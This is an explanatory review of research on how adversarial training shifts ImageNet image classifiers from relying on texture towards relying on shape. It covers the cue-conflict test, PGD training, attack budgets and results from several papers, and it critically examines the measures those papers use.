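# Adversarial Training and Reliance on Object Shape in Image Classifiers

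## Shape, texture and adversarial training: the background

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "tabby cat" or "container ship". Most classifiers in this field are neural networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. These networks tend to rely on surface texture, whereas people rely on the object's shape. They are also easy to attack, because someone who knows the network can make it misclassify a photograph with changes too slight for a person to notice. Adversarial training, the standard defence, trains the network on pictures altered in this way. This makes networks harder to fool. It also makes them classify by shape much more often than ordinary networks do, although nobody designed the method for that purpose.

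### The cue-conflict test

In an ordinary photograph of a cat, the fur and the outline belong to the same class, so we can't tell from a correct answer which of them the network used. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tried removing the texture by using black silhouettes and edge drawings, and networks recognised both much less well than people did. But a network trained only on photographs may fail on a line drawing simply because line drawings are unfamiliar. They therefore made pictures that combine the shape of one class with the texture of another.

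They started with 160 photographs of single objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 everyday categories such as airplane, bear and bicycle, and 48 photographs of textures, three per category. The animal textures were patches of skin or fur. A bottle has no such patch, so for man-made objects they used pictures filled with copies of the object. They kept only photographs that all four of the networks under test classified correctly, because blends made from photographs the networks couldn't recognise would have been impossible to interpret.

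Geirhos and colleagues then combined images from the two sets using style transfer, which adjusts an image step by step until it has the layout of one picture and the texture statistics of another. They made five blends for each of the 16 × 16 pairings of a shape category with a texture category, for a total of 1,280 images. The analysis uses 1,200 of these, excluding the 80 that pair a category with itself (such as a bicycle with bicycle texture) because their shape and texture don't conflict.

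The paper defines "texture" as an image region whose statistics are the same throughout, and "shape" as all the contours that describe an object's three-dimensional form, including those inside its silhouette.

An ImageNet network has 1,000 outputs and the test has 16 categories, so the outputs have to be mapped to the categories. Geirhos and colleagues used WordNet, a dictionary that arranges nouns in a hierarchy. "Tabby cat" sits below "cat", so an answer of tabby cat counts as cat. They do not specify how they combined the probabilities of many fine classes into one coarse category, and the method can affect the result. ImageNet has more than a hundred breeds of dog and only a few kinds of elephant, so adding up the probabilities would favour "dog" on an unclear picture, while averaging them would not.

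A standard ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network widely used in this literature, gave "tabby cat" 71.1% on a photograph of a cat. One of the test's blends showed the same cat with the texture of elephant skin. On that image, the network's top three answers were "Indian elephant" (63.9%), a lemur and a black swan, in that order.

The score that summarises all 1,200 images is the shape bias:

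$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}} + N_{\text{texture}}}$$

Here $N_{\text{shape}}$ is the number of images that the model assigns to the shape's category, and $N_{\text{texture}}$ is the number it assigns to the texture's category. A score of 0 means that all of these decisions match the texture, and a score of 1 means that they all match the shape.

Ten people took the same test. They saw each image for a fraction of a second, then a burst of visual noise, and had a second and a half to click on one of 16 icons. The instructions favoured neither shape nor texture. The participants had a shape bias of 0.96, while the standard ResNet-50 scored 0.22. The three other networks also scored below 0.5, with VGG-16 at 0.17, GoogLeNet at 0.31 and AlexNet at 0.43. Even a separate group of ten people, told to ignore the shapes and click on the texture, still showed a substantial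 shape bias.

Texture may be enough to classify ImageNet photographs. Geirhos and colleagues cite a modified ResNet-50 that can combine evidence only within patches of 9 × 9 pixels, which are far too small to contain the outline of an object. The correct class was still among its top five predictions for 70.0% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 92.9% for the unrestricted network. The unrestricted architecture can also learn to use shape, since it reached a shape bias of 0.81 after training on Stylized-ImageNet, a copy of ImageNet in which the style of a random painting replaces each picture's texture.

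### Shape bias and shape accuracy

The shape bias leaves out every image that the model assigns to neither category. Geirhos and colleagues note that a substantial fraction of the blends were hard to recognise for people and networks alike, so this omitted group is not small. A second measure, shape accuracy, divides by all the images:

$$\text{shape accuracy} = \frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{all}}}$$

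The two measures can rank the same models in opposite orders. The counts for networks A, B and C below are invented, and the last row shows the average counts expected from blind guessing among the 16 categories.

| Model | Shape answers | Texture answers | Neither | Shape bias | Shape accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 240 | 720 | 240 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| B | 240 | 80 | 880 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| C | 600 | 400 | 200 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
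| Guessing | 75 | 75 | 1,050 | 0.50 | 0.06 |

Network B recognises exactly as many shapes as network A, but its shape bias is three times as high because it recognises fewer textures. Network C finds the right shape two and a half times as often as B, yet has a lower shape bias. A guesser that never looks at the picture has a shape bias of 0.50, well above that of the real ResNet-50. This matters particularly for adversarial training, which makes networks less accurate in general, so their shape bias could rise only because they give fewer correct texture answers. Researchers have recently disputed whether the score measures the use of shape at all.

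### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a fixed limit, so that a model misclassifies it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the defence the form that most later work uses. Let $x$ be an image, $y$ its correct class and $\theta$ the weights of the network. The loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ is a number that grows as the network gives less probability to the correct class. Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss small. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the average loss small after an attacker has done the worst that the rules allow:

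$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \right]$$

The perturbation $\delta$ is the change to the image, and $S$ is the set of permitted changes. The inner maximisation is an attack on the current network, and the outer minimisation trains the network against it. If the inner maximum is small for a given image, no permitted change raises the loss much, so training aims for resistance to any attack that stays within $S$, not just one known attack.

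Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so training relies on an approximation, projected gradient descent (PGD). The attack starts at a random point within the permitted set around the image and repeats one step several times. The step begins by computing the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel value, which gives the direction in which a small change to that value raises the loss. It moves every value by a fixed amount $\alpha$ in its own loss-raising direction. Any value that has now strayed too far from the original goes back to the edge of the permitted range. In symbols, for a limit on the change to each value:

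$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left( x^{t} + \alpha \, \mathrm{sgn}\left( \nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y) \right) \right)$$

The sign function keeps only whether each gradient entry is positive or negative, and $\Pi$ projects the result back into the permitted set. Suppose a pixel value is 100 on a scale of 0 to 255, the limit is 4 and the step size is 3. Two upward steps take the value to 103 and then 106, and the projection brings it back to 104. When the limit applies to the total size of the change, the attack uses the gradient divided by its length instead of the signs, and the projection scales down the whole perturbation to fit the limit.

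An ordinary training step on the attacked images then updates the network's weights, and the attacks on the next batch target the new weights. This takes a lot of compute because every attack step needs its own gradient calculation.

Mądry and colleagues tested how good the approximation is by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of five images. The attacks ended in many different places, but the final loss values clustered tightly, with no outliers. The researchers conjectured that other attacks based on gradients would do no better than PGD. They acknowledged that isolated perturbations with much higher loss could still exist. Accuracy under PGD is therefore an upper bound on the network's accuracy against the strongest possible attacker.

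### What an attack budget allows

The attack budget, written ε, limits how large a change the attack can make, usually measured by one of two norms. The ℓ2 norm is the total size of the change, calculated as the square root of the sum of all squared changes, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. Papers on shape use both, and the numbers are very different, so comparing them takes some arithmetic.

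A standard ImageNet input has 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 values in total. If values are scaled from 0 to 1, changing every value by the same amount $c$ gives an ℓ2 norm of $c\sqrt{150{,}528}$, or about $388c$. An ℓ2 budget of 3, spread evenly, allows a change of 3/388 ≈ 0.0077 per value, which is about 2/255, or two steps on the usual 256-level scale. Under an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, an attacker can change every value by up to 0.0157, which gives an ℓ2 norm of up to about 6.1.

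By total size, the ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 is about twice as large as the ℓ2 budget of 3, but it is stricter about how much any single value can change. An ℓ2 attacker can concentrate the change in a few pixels, and a budget of 3 is enough to turn three black pixels fully white (nine values, each changed by 1, have an ℓ2 norm of 3), which the ℓ∞ rule forbids. Each rule therefore allows some changes that the other forbids, and training a network under one does not guarantee robustness under the other.

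### The cost in accuracy and the current record

Clean accuracy is accuracy on unaltered images, and robust accuracy is accuracy under a stated attack. Adversarial training usually raises robust accuracy but lowers clean accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measured the loss in clean accuracy for 30 ImageNet models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests its entries with AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. At an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, the models averaged 73.12% clean and 46.69% robust accuracy. Their clean accuracy was on average 8.52 points below that of matching architectures with ordinary training. The worst model lost more than 20 points, while one scored 0.39 points above its reference. For several architectures, Bunzel took the reference value from the original training recipe rather than from later, better ones, so the average probably understates the gap to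 the best current ordinary training. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) found a similar loss for three sizes of one transformer, a type of network that processes an image as a set of interacting patches. They reached 80.36% to 82.65% clean accuracy with ordinary training and about ten points less with adversarial training.

*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports results for four state-of-the-art robust models at the same budget. The best, a large transformer called Swin-L, has 79.7% clean accuracy and 62.3% under AutoAttack. Both figures are uncertain by a few points because they come from a sample of 1,000 images. The choice of attack affects measured accuracy here too, with a robust ResNet-101 keeping 46.5% under 100 steps of PGD but only 42.2% under AutoAttack.

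*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports what appears to be the highest published figure, 71.0% accuracy under AutoAttack, from a transformer with about a billion parameters trained on about a billion images. As of 2026, the best known defence still fails on more than a quarter of ImageNet images when each value can change by at most 4/255.

Robustness at this level does not make a network categorise as people do. Reznik and colleagues used an image generator to search for pictures that one robust network confidently put in one class and a second robust network in another, then asked 60 people to choose between the two classes. Each of the four networks tested matched individual people's choices about half the time. The two networks disagreed on every picture and only one could match the person, so the average had to be one half, but the experiment also showed that none of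 the four did clearly better than the others. A more informative comparison used 17 other robust models that had no part in making the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. A shift towards shape would be a narrower change than a shift towards human vision, and has to be measured separately.

Whether adversarial training makes a network rely on shape is a separate question from whether reliance on shape makes it robust. The shift towards shape might be a by-product of adversarial training that contributes nothing to the defence. To test whether reliance on shape produces robustness, researchers have to increase a network's reliance on shape without using adversarial examples, and then attack it.

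## The first direct test: stylized, saturated and shuffled images

*Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks* (Zhang and Zhu, 2019) tested whether adversarial training makes a network rely on shape. Zhang and Zhu altered test photographs to destroy most of the texture or most of the shape, then compared how well adversarially trained and standard networks classified them. As far as they knew, this was the first systematic comparison of this kind. Unlike the pictures in the cue-conflict test, the altered images contain no second object class, so a network can't improve its score just by recognising fewer textures.

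### Eleven networks for each dataset

Zhang and Zhu used three collections of labelled photographs. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, and its images are 32 × 32 pixels, too small to stylize or cut up, so they used it only in the saturation test. Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes and images of 64 × 64 pixels, which they enlarged to 224 × 224. Caltech-256 has 30,607 images in 257 categories, at much higher resolution, and they set aside a fifth of the images for testing.

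Each dataset had eleven networks, all of them ResNet-18s, a smaller relative of the ResNet-50. Seven were trained on 20-step PGD attacks, four with ℓ∞ budgets of 1, 2, 4 and 8/255 and three with ℓ2 budgets. Two were trained on the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an attack that takes a single large step instead of many small ones. The last two were trained only on unaltered images. On Tiny ImageNet and Caltech-256, all eleven started from weights trained on ImageNet, so these experiments show how further training on attacks changes a network that has already learned from ordinary photographs.

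The ℓ2 budgets for the 224 × 224 images were 4, 8 and 12. A budget of 12, spread evenly over all the pixel values, allows a change of about 8/255 to each, close to the largest ℓ∞ budget. The networks trained with these two budgets were about equally robust on Caltech-256, with 31.36% and 31.16% accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, while the standard network scored 0%.

One of the two networks trained without attacks was a control for accuracy. Adversarial training at 8/255 had lowered clean accuracy on Caltech-256 from 83.32% to 66.41%, and a less accurate network might react differently to distorted images for that reason alone. Zhang and Zhu therefore trained a network on unaltered images but left it underfitted, so it learned the task less well than it could have. Its clean accuracy was 69.04% on Caltech-256 and 86.79% on CIFAR-10, within three points of the network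 trained at 8/255. The gap was wider on Tiny ImageNet, where the underfitted network scored 60.05% and the adversarially trained one 54.42%.

The control also matters because of how they scored the tests. For each network, they selected the images it classified correctly when unaltered, then measured how many it still classified correctly after distortion. This avoids penalising a network for images it never recognised, but it also means that each network is tested on a different set of images. A weaker network is tested mainly on easy photographs, which may survive distortion better. The underfitted network benefits from this selection roughly as much as the adversarially trained one, so lower accuracy can't easily explain a gap between those two.

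The table shows the main results for three of the networks, in per cent. The first row is accuracy on all unaltered test images, and the other rows use the selected images only.

| Test | Caltech-256: standard | Caltech-256: underfitted | Caltech-256: adversarial, ℓ∞ 8/255 | Tiny ImageNet: standard | Tiny ImageNet: underfitted | Tiny ImageNet: adversarial, ℓ∞ 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
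| Unaltered | 83.32 | 69.04 | 66.41 | 72.02 | 60.05 | 54.42 |
| Stylized | 16.83 | 9.75 | 19.75 | 7.25 | 7.16 | 18.81 |
| Saturated, level 1024 | 20.03 | 23.08 | 51.91 | 1.93 | 2.65 | 33.96 |
| Shuffled, 2 × 2 patches | 84.76 | 75.59 | 58.13 | 66.73 | 59.22 | 41.08 |
| Shuffled, 4 × 4 patches | 51.50 | 33.41 | 20.14 | 24.87 | 23.62 | 16.05 |
| Shuffled, 8 × 8 patches | 10.84 | 6.03 | 7.70 | 4.48 | 4.38 | 6.83 |

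### Stylized images

Zhang and Zhu gave every test image the style of a randomly chosen painting, as Geirhos and colleagues had done to make Stylized-ImageNet. The method, from *Arbitrary Style Transfer in Real-time with Adaptive Instance Normalization* (2017), runs the photograph through a network and adjusts the statistics of the resulting features to match the painting's. These statistics carry much of what people see as style. None of the classifiers they tested had trained on stylized images.

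On Tiny ImageNet, the adversarially trained network still classified 18.81% of its images correctly, against 7.25% for the standard network and 7.16% for the underfitted one. The two controls scored almost the same, so lower clean accuracy doesn't explain the gain. On Caltech-256, the gain over the standard network was much smaller, 19.75% against 16.83%. The underfitted network scored only 9.75%, which suggests that underfitting by itself hurts performance on this dataset and that adversarial training more than offset the harm.

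The Caltech-256 result is even weaker if we count all the test images. Multiplying each score by the network's clean accuracy gives the share of the whole test set that it classified correctly both before and after stylization. This share is 14.0% for the standard network and 13.1% for the network trained at 8/255, so adversarial training no longer shows an advantage. It still does on Tiny ImageNet, where the share is 5.2% for the standard network and 10.2% for the adversarially trained one.

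All nine adversarially trained networks beat both controls on both datasets, but a larger perturbation budget did not help here. On Caltech-256, the ℓ∞ network with the smallest budget, 1/255, did slightly better (22.07%) than the one with the largest. Training against a very weak attack is enough to produce most of the change in how networks respond to stylized images. *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (2020) reports that adversarially trained networks also beat standard ones when trained on full ImageNet and tested on stylized images, black-and-white images and silhouettes.

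### Saturated images

Saturation pushes pixel values towards black or white. Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019), in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, introduced it for a different purpose, to study how the distribution of pixel values affects the robustness that adversarial training can reach. For a pixel value $v$ between 0 and 1 and a saturation level $p$, the new value is

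$$v^{(p)} = \frac{\mathrm{sign}(2v-1)\,|2v-1|^{2/p}}{2} + \frac{1}{2}$$

At $p = 2$ the image doesn't change. Higher $p$ moves every pixel value away from mid-grey (0.5), until only 0 and 1 remain at infinity. Lower $p$ moves every pixel value towards mid-grey, which fades the image.

At saturation level 8, neighbouring pixel values of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 become about 0.17, 0.83 and 0.94. The step from 0.4 to 0.6, which crosses mid-grey, more than triples, while the step from 0.6 to 0.8 shrinks by nearly half. At level 1024, the first two values are practically black and white, and the last two are indistinguishable. Saturation therefore removes fine variation within bright and dark regions and sharpens the borders between them. However, it separates texture from shape imperfectly, because a texture of dark and light stripes also crosses mid-grey and becomes sharper, and the outline of a pale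 object on a pale background disappears.

Saturation gave the clearest difference. At level 1024 on Caltech-256, the network trained at 8/255 still correctly classified 51.91% of the images it had classified correctly before saturation, more than twice the share for either control. On Tiny ImageNet the figure was 33.96%, with both controls below 3%, and on CIFAR-10 it was 64.64%, against 31.06% for the standard network and 26.13% for the underfitted one. This time the advantage remains when the whole Caltech-256 test set is counted (34.5% against 16.7% for the standard network).

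Accuracy on saturated Caltech-256 images rose with the ℓ∞ training budget, from 34.80% at 1/255 to 37.83%, 45.45% and 51.91% at successively larger budgets. Accuracy on stylized images showed no such rise, although both distortions are supposed to remove texture and keep shape. So the two tests can't be measuring exactly the same ability, and it would be a mistake to treat either score as a measure of how much a network relies on shape.

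Adversarial training did not make the networks more robust to every distortion. Levels below 2 fade the image, and at level 0.5 on Caltech-256 the network trained at 8/255 kept 53.47%, less than the standard network's 57.45% and the underfitted network's 63.36%.

### Shuffled patches

The third distortion keeps the texture and breaks up the shape. Zhang and Zhu cut each image into a grid of 2 × 2, 4 × 4 or 8 × 8 patches and put the patches back in random order. If adversarially trained networks rely more on shape, they should do worse than standard ones on these images.

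On the two coarser grids, shuffling hurt the adversarially trained networks more than the standard ones. With 4 × 4 patches on Caltech-256, the standard network still classified 51.50% of its images correctly, compared with 20.14% for the network adversarially trained at 8/255. The underfitted network scored 33.41%, so underfitting, rather than adversarial training, may explain more than half of that gap. The adversarially trained network was still 13 points below the underfitted one, and nearly 8 points below it on Tiny ImageNet. With 8 × 8 patches every network did badly, which Zhang and Zhu attribute to the severe loss of information, and the ranking on Tiny ImageNet was slightly reversed.

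Shuffling mainly removes the arrangement of an object's parts. In a 224 × 224 image, each patch of a 4 × 4 grid is 56 pixels wide, large enough to hold the full outline of an eye or a wheel. A network could therefore do well on shuffled images by recognising small shapes, without relying especially on texture. Shuffling also creates straight edges where the patches meet, which might mislead a network that responds strongly to contours.

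*Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition for Image Classification* (2025) later dropped shuffling as a way to isolate texture, because shuffled images were almost trivial for some architectures and very hard for others. Zhang and Zhu compared networks of one architecture, so this doesn't undermine their ranking, but the size of the gap might be quite different for another architecture.

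### Frequency filters

Zhang and Zhu added a test on Caltech-256 that filters images by spatial frequency. Fourier analysis describes an image as a sum of wave patterns, from gradual changes across the whole picture to variation between neighboring pixels. A low-pass filter keeps only the gradual changes, which blurs the image, while a high-pass filter keeps only the fine detail.

The idea came from Jo and Bengio's *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities* (2017). Natural images have most of their energy in the low and middle frequencies, so people can still recognise the object after careful low-pass filtering. But networks trained on unaltered images did much worse on the filtered versions, with gaps of more than 18 percentage points. Jo and Bengio concluded that networks tend to learn surface statistics of their training images.

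| Filter, Caltech-256 | Standard | Underfitted | Adversarial, ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-pass | 15.8 | 14.5 | 71.1 |
| High-pass | 16.5 | 17.6 | 3.6 |
| Random | 73.5 | 62.2 | 73.4 |

The figures are again percentages of the images that each network first classified correctly. The standard and adversarially trained networks do equally well under the random filter, which deletes all frequencies with equal probability. A large gap, 71.1% against 15.8%, appears only when the filter removes all the fine detail, and it reverses when only the fine detail is left. Zhang and Zhu give neither the filter's cut-off nor the training budget of the adversarially trained network, so the exact size of the gap is hard to interpret.

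They take the result as support for their view of shape, arguing that texture is mostly high-frequency and contours are more low-frequency. The match is loose, because a sharp outline also contains high frequencies and a coarse texture, such as a zebra's stripes, has strong low ones. The standard network also did equally badly on both kinds of filtered image, so fine detail seems to be necessary for it but not sufficient. The test does show that the adversarially trained network can classify most images without fine detail, and a later section considers whether that explains the shift towards shape.

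### Sensitivity maps

The distortion tests measure which changes a network can tolerate. Zhang and Zhu also looked at which pixels its answer depends on in a given image, using the input gradient. A plain gradient usually looks like visual noise, so they mostly used SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of many noisy copies of the image:

$$E = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\partial \log p_c(x + g_i)}{\partial x}$$

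Here $p_c$ is the probability the network assigns to class $c$, and each $g_i$ is a fresh sample of random noise. They used 100 copies and noise with a standard deviation of a tenth of the range of pixel values.

The adversarially trained networks' maps were sparse and concentrated on the object's contours, whether the image was unaltered, saturated or stylized. The standard network's maps were noisier and followed the object less closely, even on a picture of a dog that saturation had turned almost black and white. Plain gradients showed the same difference, so the averaging did not create it.

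This evidence is weaker than the accuracy figures because it comes from looking at example pictures. Adversarial training also may not be necessary for clean maps, since *SmoothGrad* (2017) reports that adding ordinary random noise to the images during training makes a network's maps sharper.

### Training against spatial warping

One kind of adversarial training gave a different result. *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) describes an attack that moves pixels instead of changing their brightness or colour. It searches for a small displacement for each pixel, which determines where in the original image that pixel's new value comes from. The search tries to make the network misclassify the result, with a penalty for moving neighbouring pixels differently so that the distortion stays smooth. People barely notice the change, but it can be large by the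 ℓ2 or ℓ∞ norm, much as shifting a whole photograph by one pixel changes many pixel values.

When Zhang and Zhu trained a network against this attack, it was no more robust to PGD than a standard network. They call its sensitivity maps "still quite different" but don't make clear which network's maps they are comparing them with. They also report that the average distance between maps was close to the standard network's figure and much higher than the PGD-trained network's. The effects of adversarial training may therefore depend heavily on the kind of attack. Zhang and Zhu report no stylized or shuffled scores for the warped-image network, so it is unclear whether it relied on shape any more than a standard network.

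In their conference slides, Zhang and Zhu offer an explanation that would fit this result. PGD often changes local features, so training on PGD examples works like data augmentation that makes a network more robust to damage to those features. Smooth warping bends outlines but leaves local texture largely intact, so training on warped images would not have this effect.

Zhang and Zhu close by asking whether a network that captures more global features, or is less sensitive to texture, would resist attack without adversarial training. They cite two partial answers. Xie and colleagues, in *Feature denoising for improving adversarial robustness* (2018), added layers that connect distant parts of an image, but combined them with adversarial training. Luo and colleagues, in *Random mask* (2018), removed randomly selected neurons before training to reduce the network's focus on local texture. They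 reported better robustness against attackers who cannot see inside the network, which is an easier test than attackers with full access.

In Zhang and Zhu's Tiny ImageNet results, the FGSM network with the larger budget still classified 15.07% of its stylized images correctly, twice the standard network's share, but its accuracy under the PGD attack was 0.01%. Its gain in percentage points was much smaller on fully saturated images, where it scored 5.82% against the standard network's 1.93%. One network can't settle the question, but it does show that better recognition of stylized images doesn't guarantee any resistance to PGD.

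## ImageNet networks on the cue-conflict test, and what changed inside them

Zhang and Zhu compared small networks on fairly small datasets, and none of their distorted images combined the shape of one class with the texture of another. Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) ran the cue-conflict test on networks trained on the whole of ImageNet, then examined the networks' filters and neurons for changes that could explain the result. Reliance on texture might be harder to reduce in these networks, because ImageNet includes about 150 species of four-legged animal that they have to tell apart. The paper, *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, exists in several revisions with slightly different figures, and some claims in its text are stronger than its tables support.

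### Three pairs of networks

For each of three convolutional architectures, AlexNet, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, Chen and colleagues took a publicly available standard network and trained a second network only on adversarial examples. They generated these examples with PGD, using an ℓ2 budget of 3 and seven steps of size 0.5. Seven steps cover a distance of at most 3.5, barely more than the budget, so this is a light attack compared with AutoAttack or 100-step PGD.

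| Architecture | Clean accuracy: standard | Clean accuracy: adversarial | Under attack: standard | Under attack: adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.52 | 39.83 | 0.18 | 22.27 |
| GoogLeNet | 69.78 | 43.57 | 0.08 | 31.23 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.13 | 57.90 | 0.35 | 36.11 |

All figures in the table are percentages. Those in the last two columns come from the same seven-step attack that the networks trained on, so a stronger attack would probably give lower numbers. Two of the clean figures are also in doubt. *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?* (Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up that shares two authors with the earlier paper, reports clean accuracies of 50.94% for the adversarially trained GoogLeNet and 56.25% for the ResNet-50, but the same accuracies under attack. Adversarial training therefore lowers GoogLeNet's clean accuracy by between 19 and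 26 points.

### Shape and texture answers

Chen and colleagues converted the 1,000 outputs into 16 categories by averaging the probabilities of all the fine classes in each category. The shape bias counts only images that received a shape or texture answer. Depending on the network, that was 669 to 877 of the 1,200 images, so each score leaves out 27% to 44% of the test.

| Architecture | Shape bias: standard | Shape bias: adversarial |
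|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 26.39% | 65.32% |
| GoogLeNet | 25.08% | 65.56% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.20% | 70.36% |
| Mean | 24.56% | 67.08% |

All three networks went from mostly texture answers to mostly shape answers. The share of texture answers fell from 75.4% to 32.9%, a factor of about 2.3. The paper describes this as a 2.7-fold drop in texture bias, but 2.7 is the factor by which the share of shape answers rose.

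The standard ResNet-50 has the same shape-bias score that Geirhos and colleagues reported, but the standard AlexNet doesn't (0.26 here, 0.43 in their paper). Different trained copies of AlexNet, or a different way of combining the probabilities, might explain this. Either way, a difference of a few points between scores from different papers may not be meaningful, but the effect of adversarial training is much larger than that.

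Shape bias can rise just because a weaker network recognises fewer textures. The range of counts rules this out as the only cause here, assuming the percentages are plain shares of the counted images. Even if the standard ResNet-50 had the highest possible count, 877, and the adversarially trained one the lowest, 669, the standard network would have given about 195 shape answers and the adversarially trained one about 471. Shape accuracy therefore rose from at most 16% to at least 39%. The same worst-case calculation gives 1.9 times as many shape answers for AlexNet and about twice as many for GoogLeNet. Texture answers also fell, by at least half for ResNet-50, so both changes contribute to the higher score.

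A later revision of the paper adds two ResNet-50s trained by AdvProp, which mixes ordinary photographs with adversarial examples. Their shape biases were 31.75% and 36.89%, above the standard network's but far below that of the network trained on adversarial examples alone. Chen and colleagues take this progression as strong evidence that ordinary ImageNet photographs make a network rely more on texture and adversarial examples make it rely more on shape.

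The AdvProp networks would also be an important counterexample if their reported robustness is real. They kept 69.02% and 73.55% accuracy under the seven-step attack, about twice the figure for the network trained only on adversarial examples, while still following texture most of the time. But the second network lost less than four points of accuracy to the attack, while the adversarially trained ResNet-50 lost more than 20. That would be a surprisingly strong defence, and one short attack isn't enough to establish it. The descriptions of the training also conflict. The two networks are labelled PGD1 and PGD5. The revision says these numbers are attack budgets, while Nourelahi and colleagues say they are numbers of attack steps.

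### Images with one cue removed

A network that prefers shape when the two cues conflict may still be poor at recognising shape alone. Chen and colleagues therefore also tested images with one cue removed. For each architecture they used only photographs that both the standard and the adversarially trained network classified correctly, which left 17,693 for AlexNet, 20,238 for GoogLeNet and 27,343 for ResNet-50. This is a fairer comparison than Zhang and Zhu's, which tested each network on its own set of images.

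To remove shape, they scrambled the photographs in patches, using the same three grids as Zhang and Zhu. For images with little or no usable texture, they used three methods:

- Style transfer gave each photograph the texture of a random painting.
- A tracing program reduced each photograph to regions of pure black and white.
- A segmentation network found the object's outline, which they turned into a silhouette. This test covers only photographs from the 16 cue-conflict categories, and any fine class within the right category counts as correct.

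The table gives accuracy in per cent. For scrambled images, this is averaged over the three grids. The last row is from a separate test on corrupted photographs.

| Test | AlexNet: standard | AlexNet: adversarial | GoogLeNet: standard | GoogLeNet: adversarial | ResNet-50: standard | ResNet-50: adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scrambled | 34.59 | 16.92 | 49.74 | 31.15 | 58.04 | 34.46 |
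| Stylized | 6.31 | 9.11 | 13.74 | 12.54 | 10.68 | 15.62 |
| Black-and-white | 20.08 | 35.25 | 43.48 | 44.55 | 16.96 | 53.89 |
| Silhouette | 7.72 | 9.30 | 10.17 | 24.12 | 3.95 | 22.30 |
| Corrupted | 35.06 | 44.94 | 58.27 | 38.76 | 56.92 | 48.80 |

Scrambling hurt every adversarially trained network more than its standard counterpart, with accuracy lower by a factor of 1.6 to 2.0. This experiment had no underfitted control like Zhang and Zhu's, so these factors may overstate the effect of adversarial training itself.

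The paper's table shows that the adversarially trained networks did better in eight of the nine comparisons on texture-less images, although the text describes the improvement as consistent across all three kinds of image. The exception is GoogLeNet, whose accuracy on stylized images fell from 13.74% to 12.54% after adversarial training. With more than 20,000 test images, this drop is too large to be due to chance in the selection of photographs, although another training run might give a different result.

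The gains are also uneven. GoogLeNet improved by only one point on black-and-white images but more than doubled its score on silhouettes, whereas AlexNet improved by 15 points on black-and-white images but by less than two on silhouettes. Only ResNet-50 improved clearly on all three tests. Its largest gain was on black-and-white images, which resemble the saturated images on which Zhang and Zhu found their clearest result. The three tests can't be interchangeable measures of one ability to use shape, since the same training changed the scores by such different amounts.

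The silhouette scores are low even with the lenient scoring. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 classified 70% of the counted cue-conflict images by shape, but it recognised fewer than a quarter of the silhouettes of objects that it had classified correctly in photographs. Some of the automatic outlines are probably poor. Silhouettes also lack the contours inside the object, which these networks may well need and which count as shape under the definition Geirhos and colleagues used.

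### Corrupted photographs

Chen and colleagues also used ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with 15 common types of corruption such as noise, blur, fog and heavy JPEG compression. Geirhos and colleagues had found that networks trained on stylized images handled many of these corruptions better than standard networks did, so greater reliance on shape might help in general.

According to the text of the 2021 version, adversarially trained networks did no better than standard ones on these images. In its table, AlexNet gained almost ten points, while GoogLeNet lost almost 20 and ResNet-50 about eight. The later revision still shows a gain of about ten points for AlexNet and a loss of 19 for GoogLeNet, but no loss for ResNet-50, with averages of 51.70% for the standard network and 51.72% for the adversarially trained one. Averaging the revision's own figures for the 15 corruptions gives slightly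 different results for ResNet-50, 49.8% and 48.9%, but these are also nearly level.

The averages combine large gains and large losses. AlexNet's accuracy rose from about 10% to about 54% on the three types of noise, which accounts for nearly nine points of its ten-point average gain. It fell from 27.71% to 1.59% on fog and from 18.07% to 1.94% on reduced contrast. ResNet-50 lost even more on these two corruptions, falling from 64.46% to 3.72% on fog and from 61.50% to 3.40% on reduced contrast. Its accuracy doubled to 50.93% on glass blur, which scrambles fine detail locally.

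These adversarially trained networks almost completely failed on images with fog or low contrast, even though people can often still see an object's outline clearly in such images. A network that relied on shape as people do should have coped reasonably well. Zhang and Zhu found a milder form of the same weakness on faded images. Adversarial training seems to produce networks that use outlines only if the contrast across them is strong. Chen and colleagues caution that ImageNet-C changes both shape and texture, so a gain or loss on it is weak evidence of reliance on either.

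### Smoother filters in two of the three networks

A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across its input. Each filter produces a map, called a channel, of where its pattern occurs. Chen and colleagues treat each channel as one neuron.

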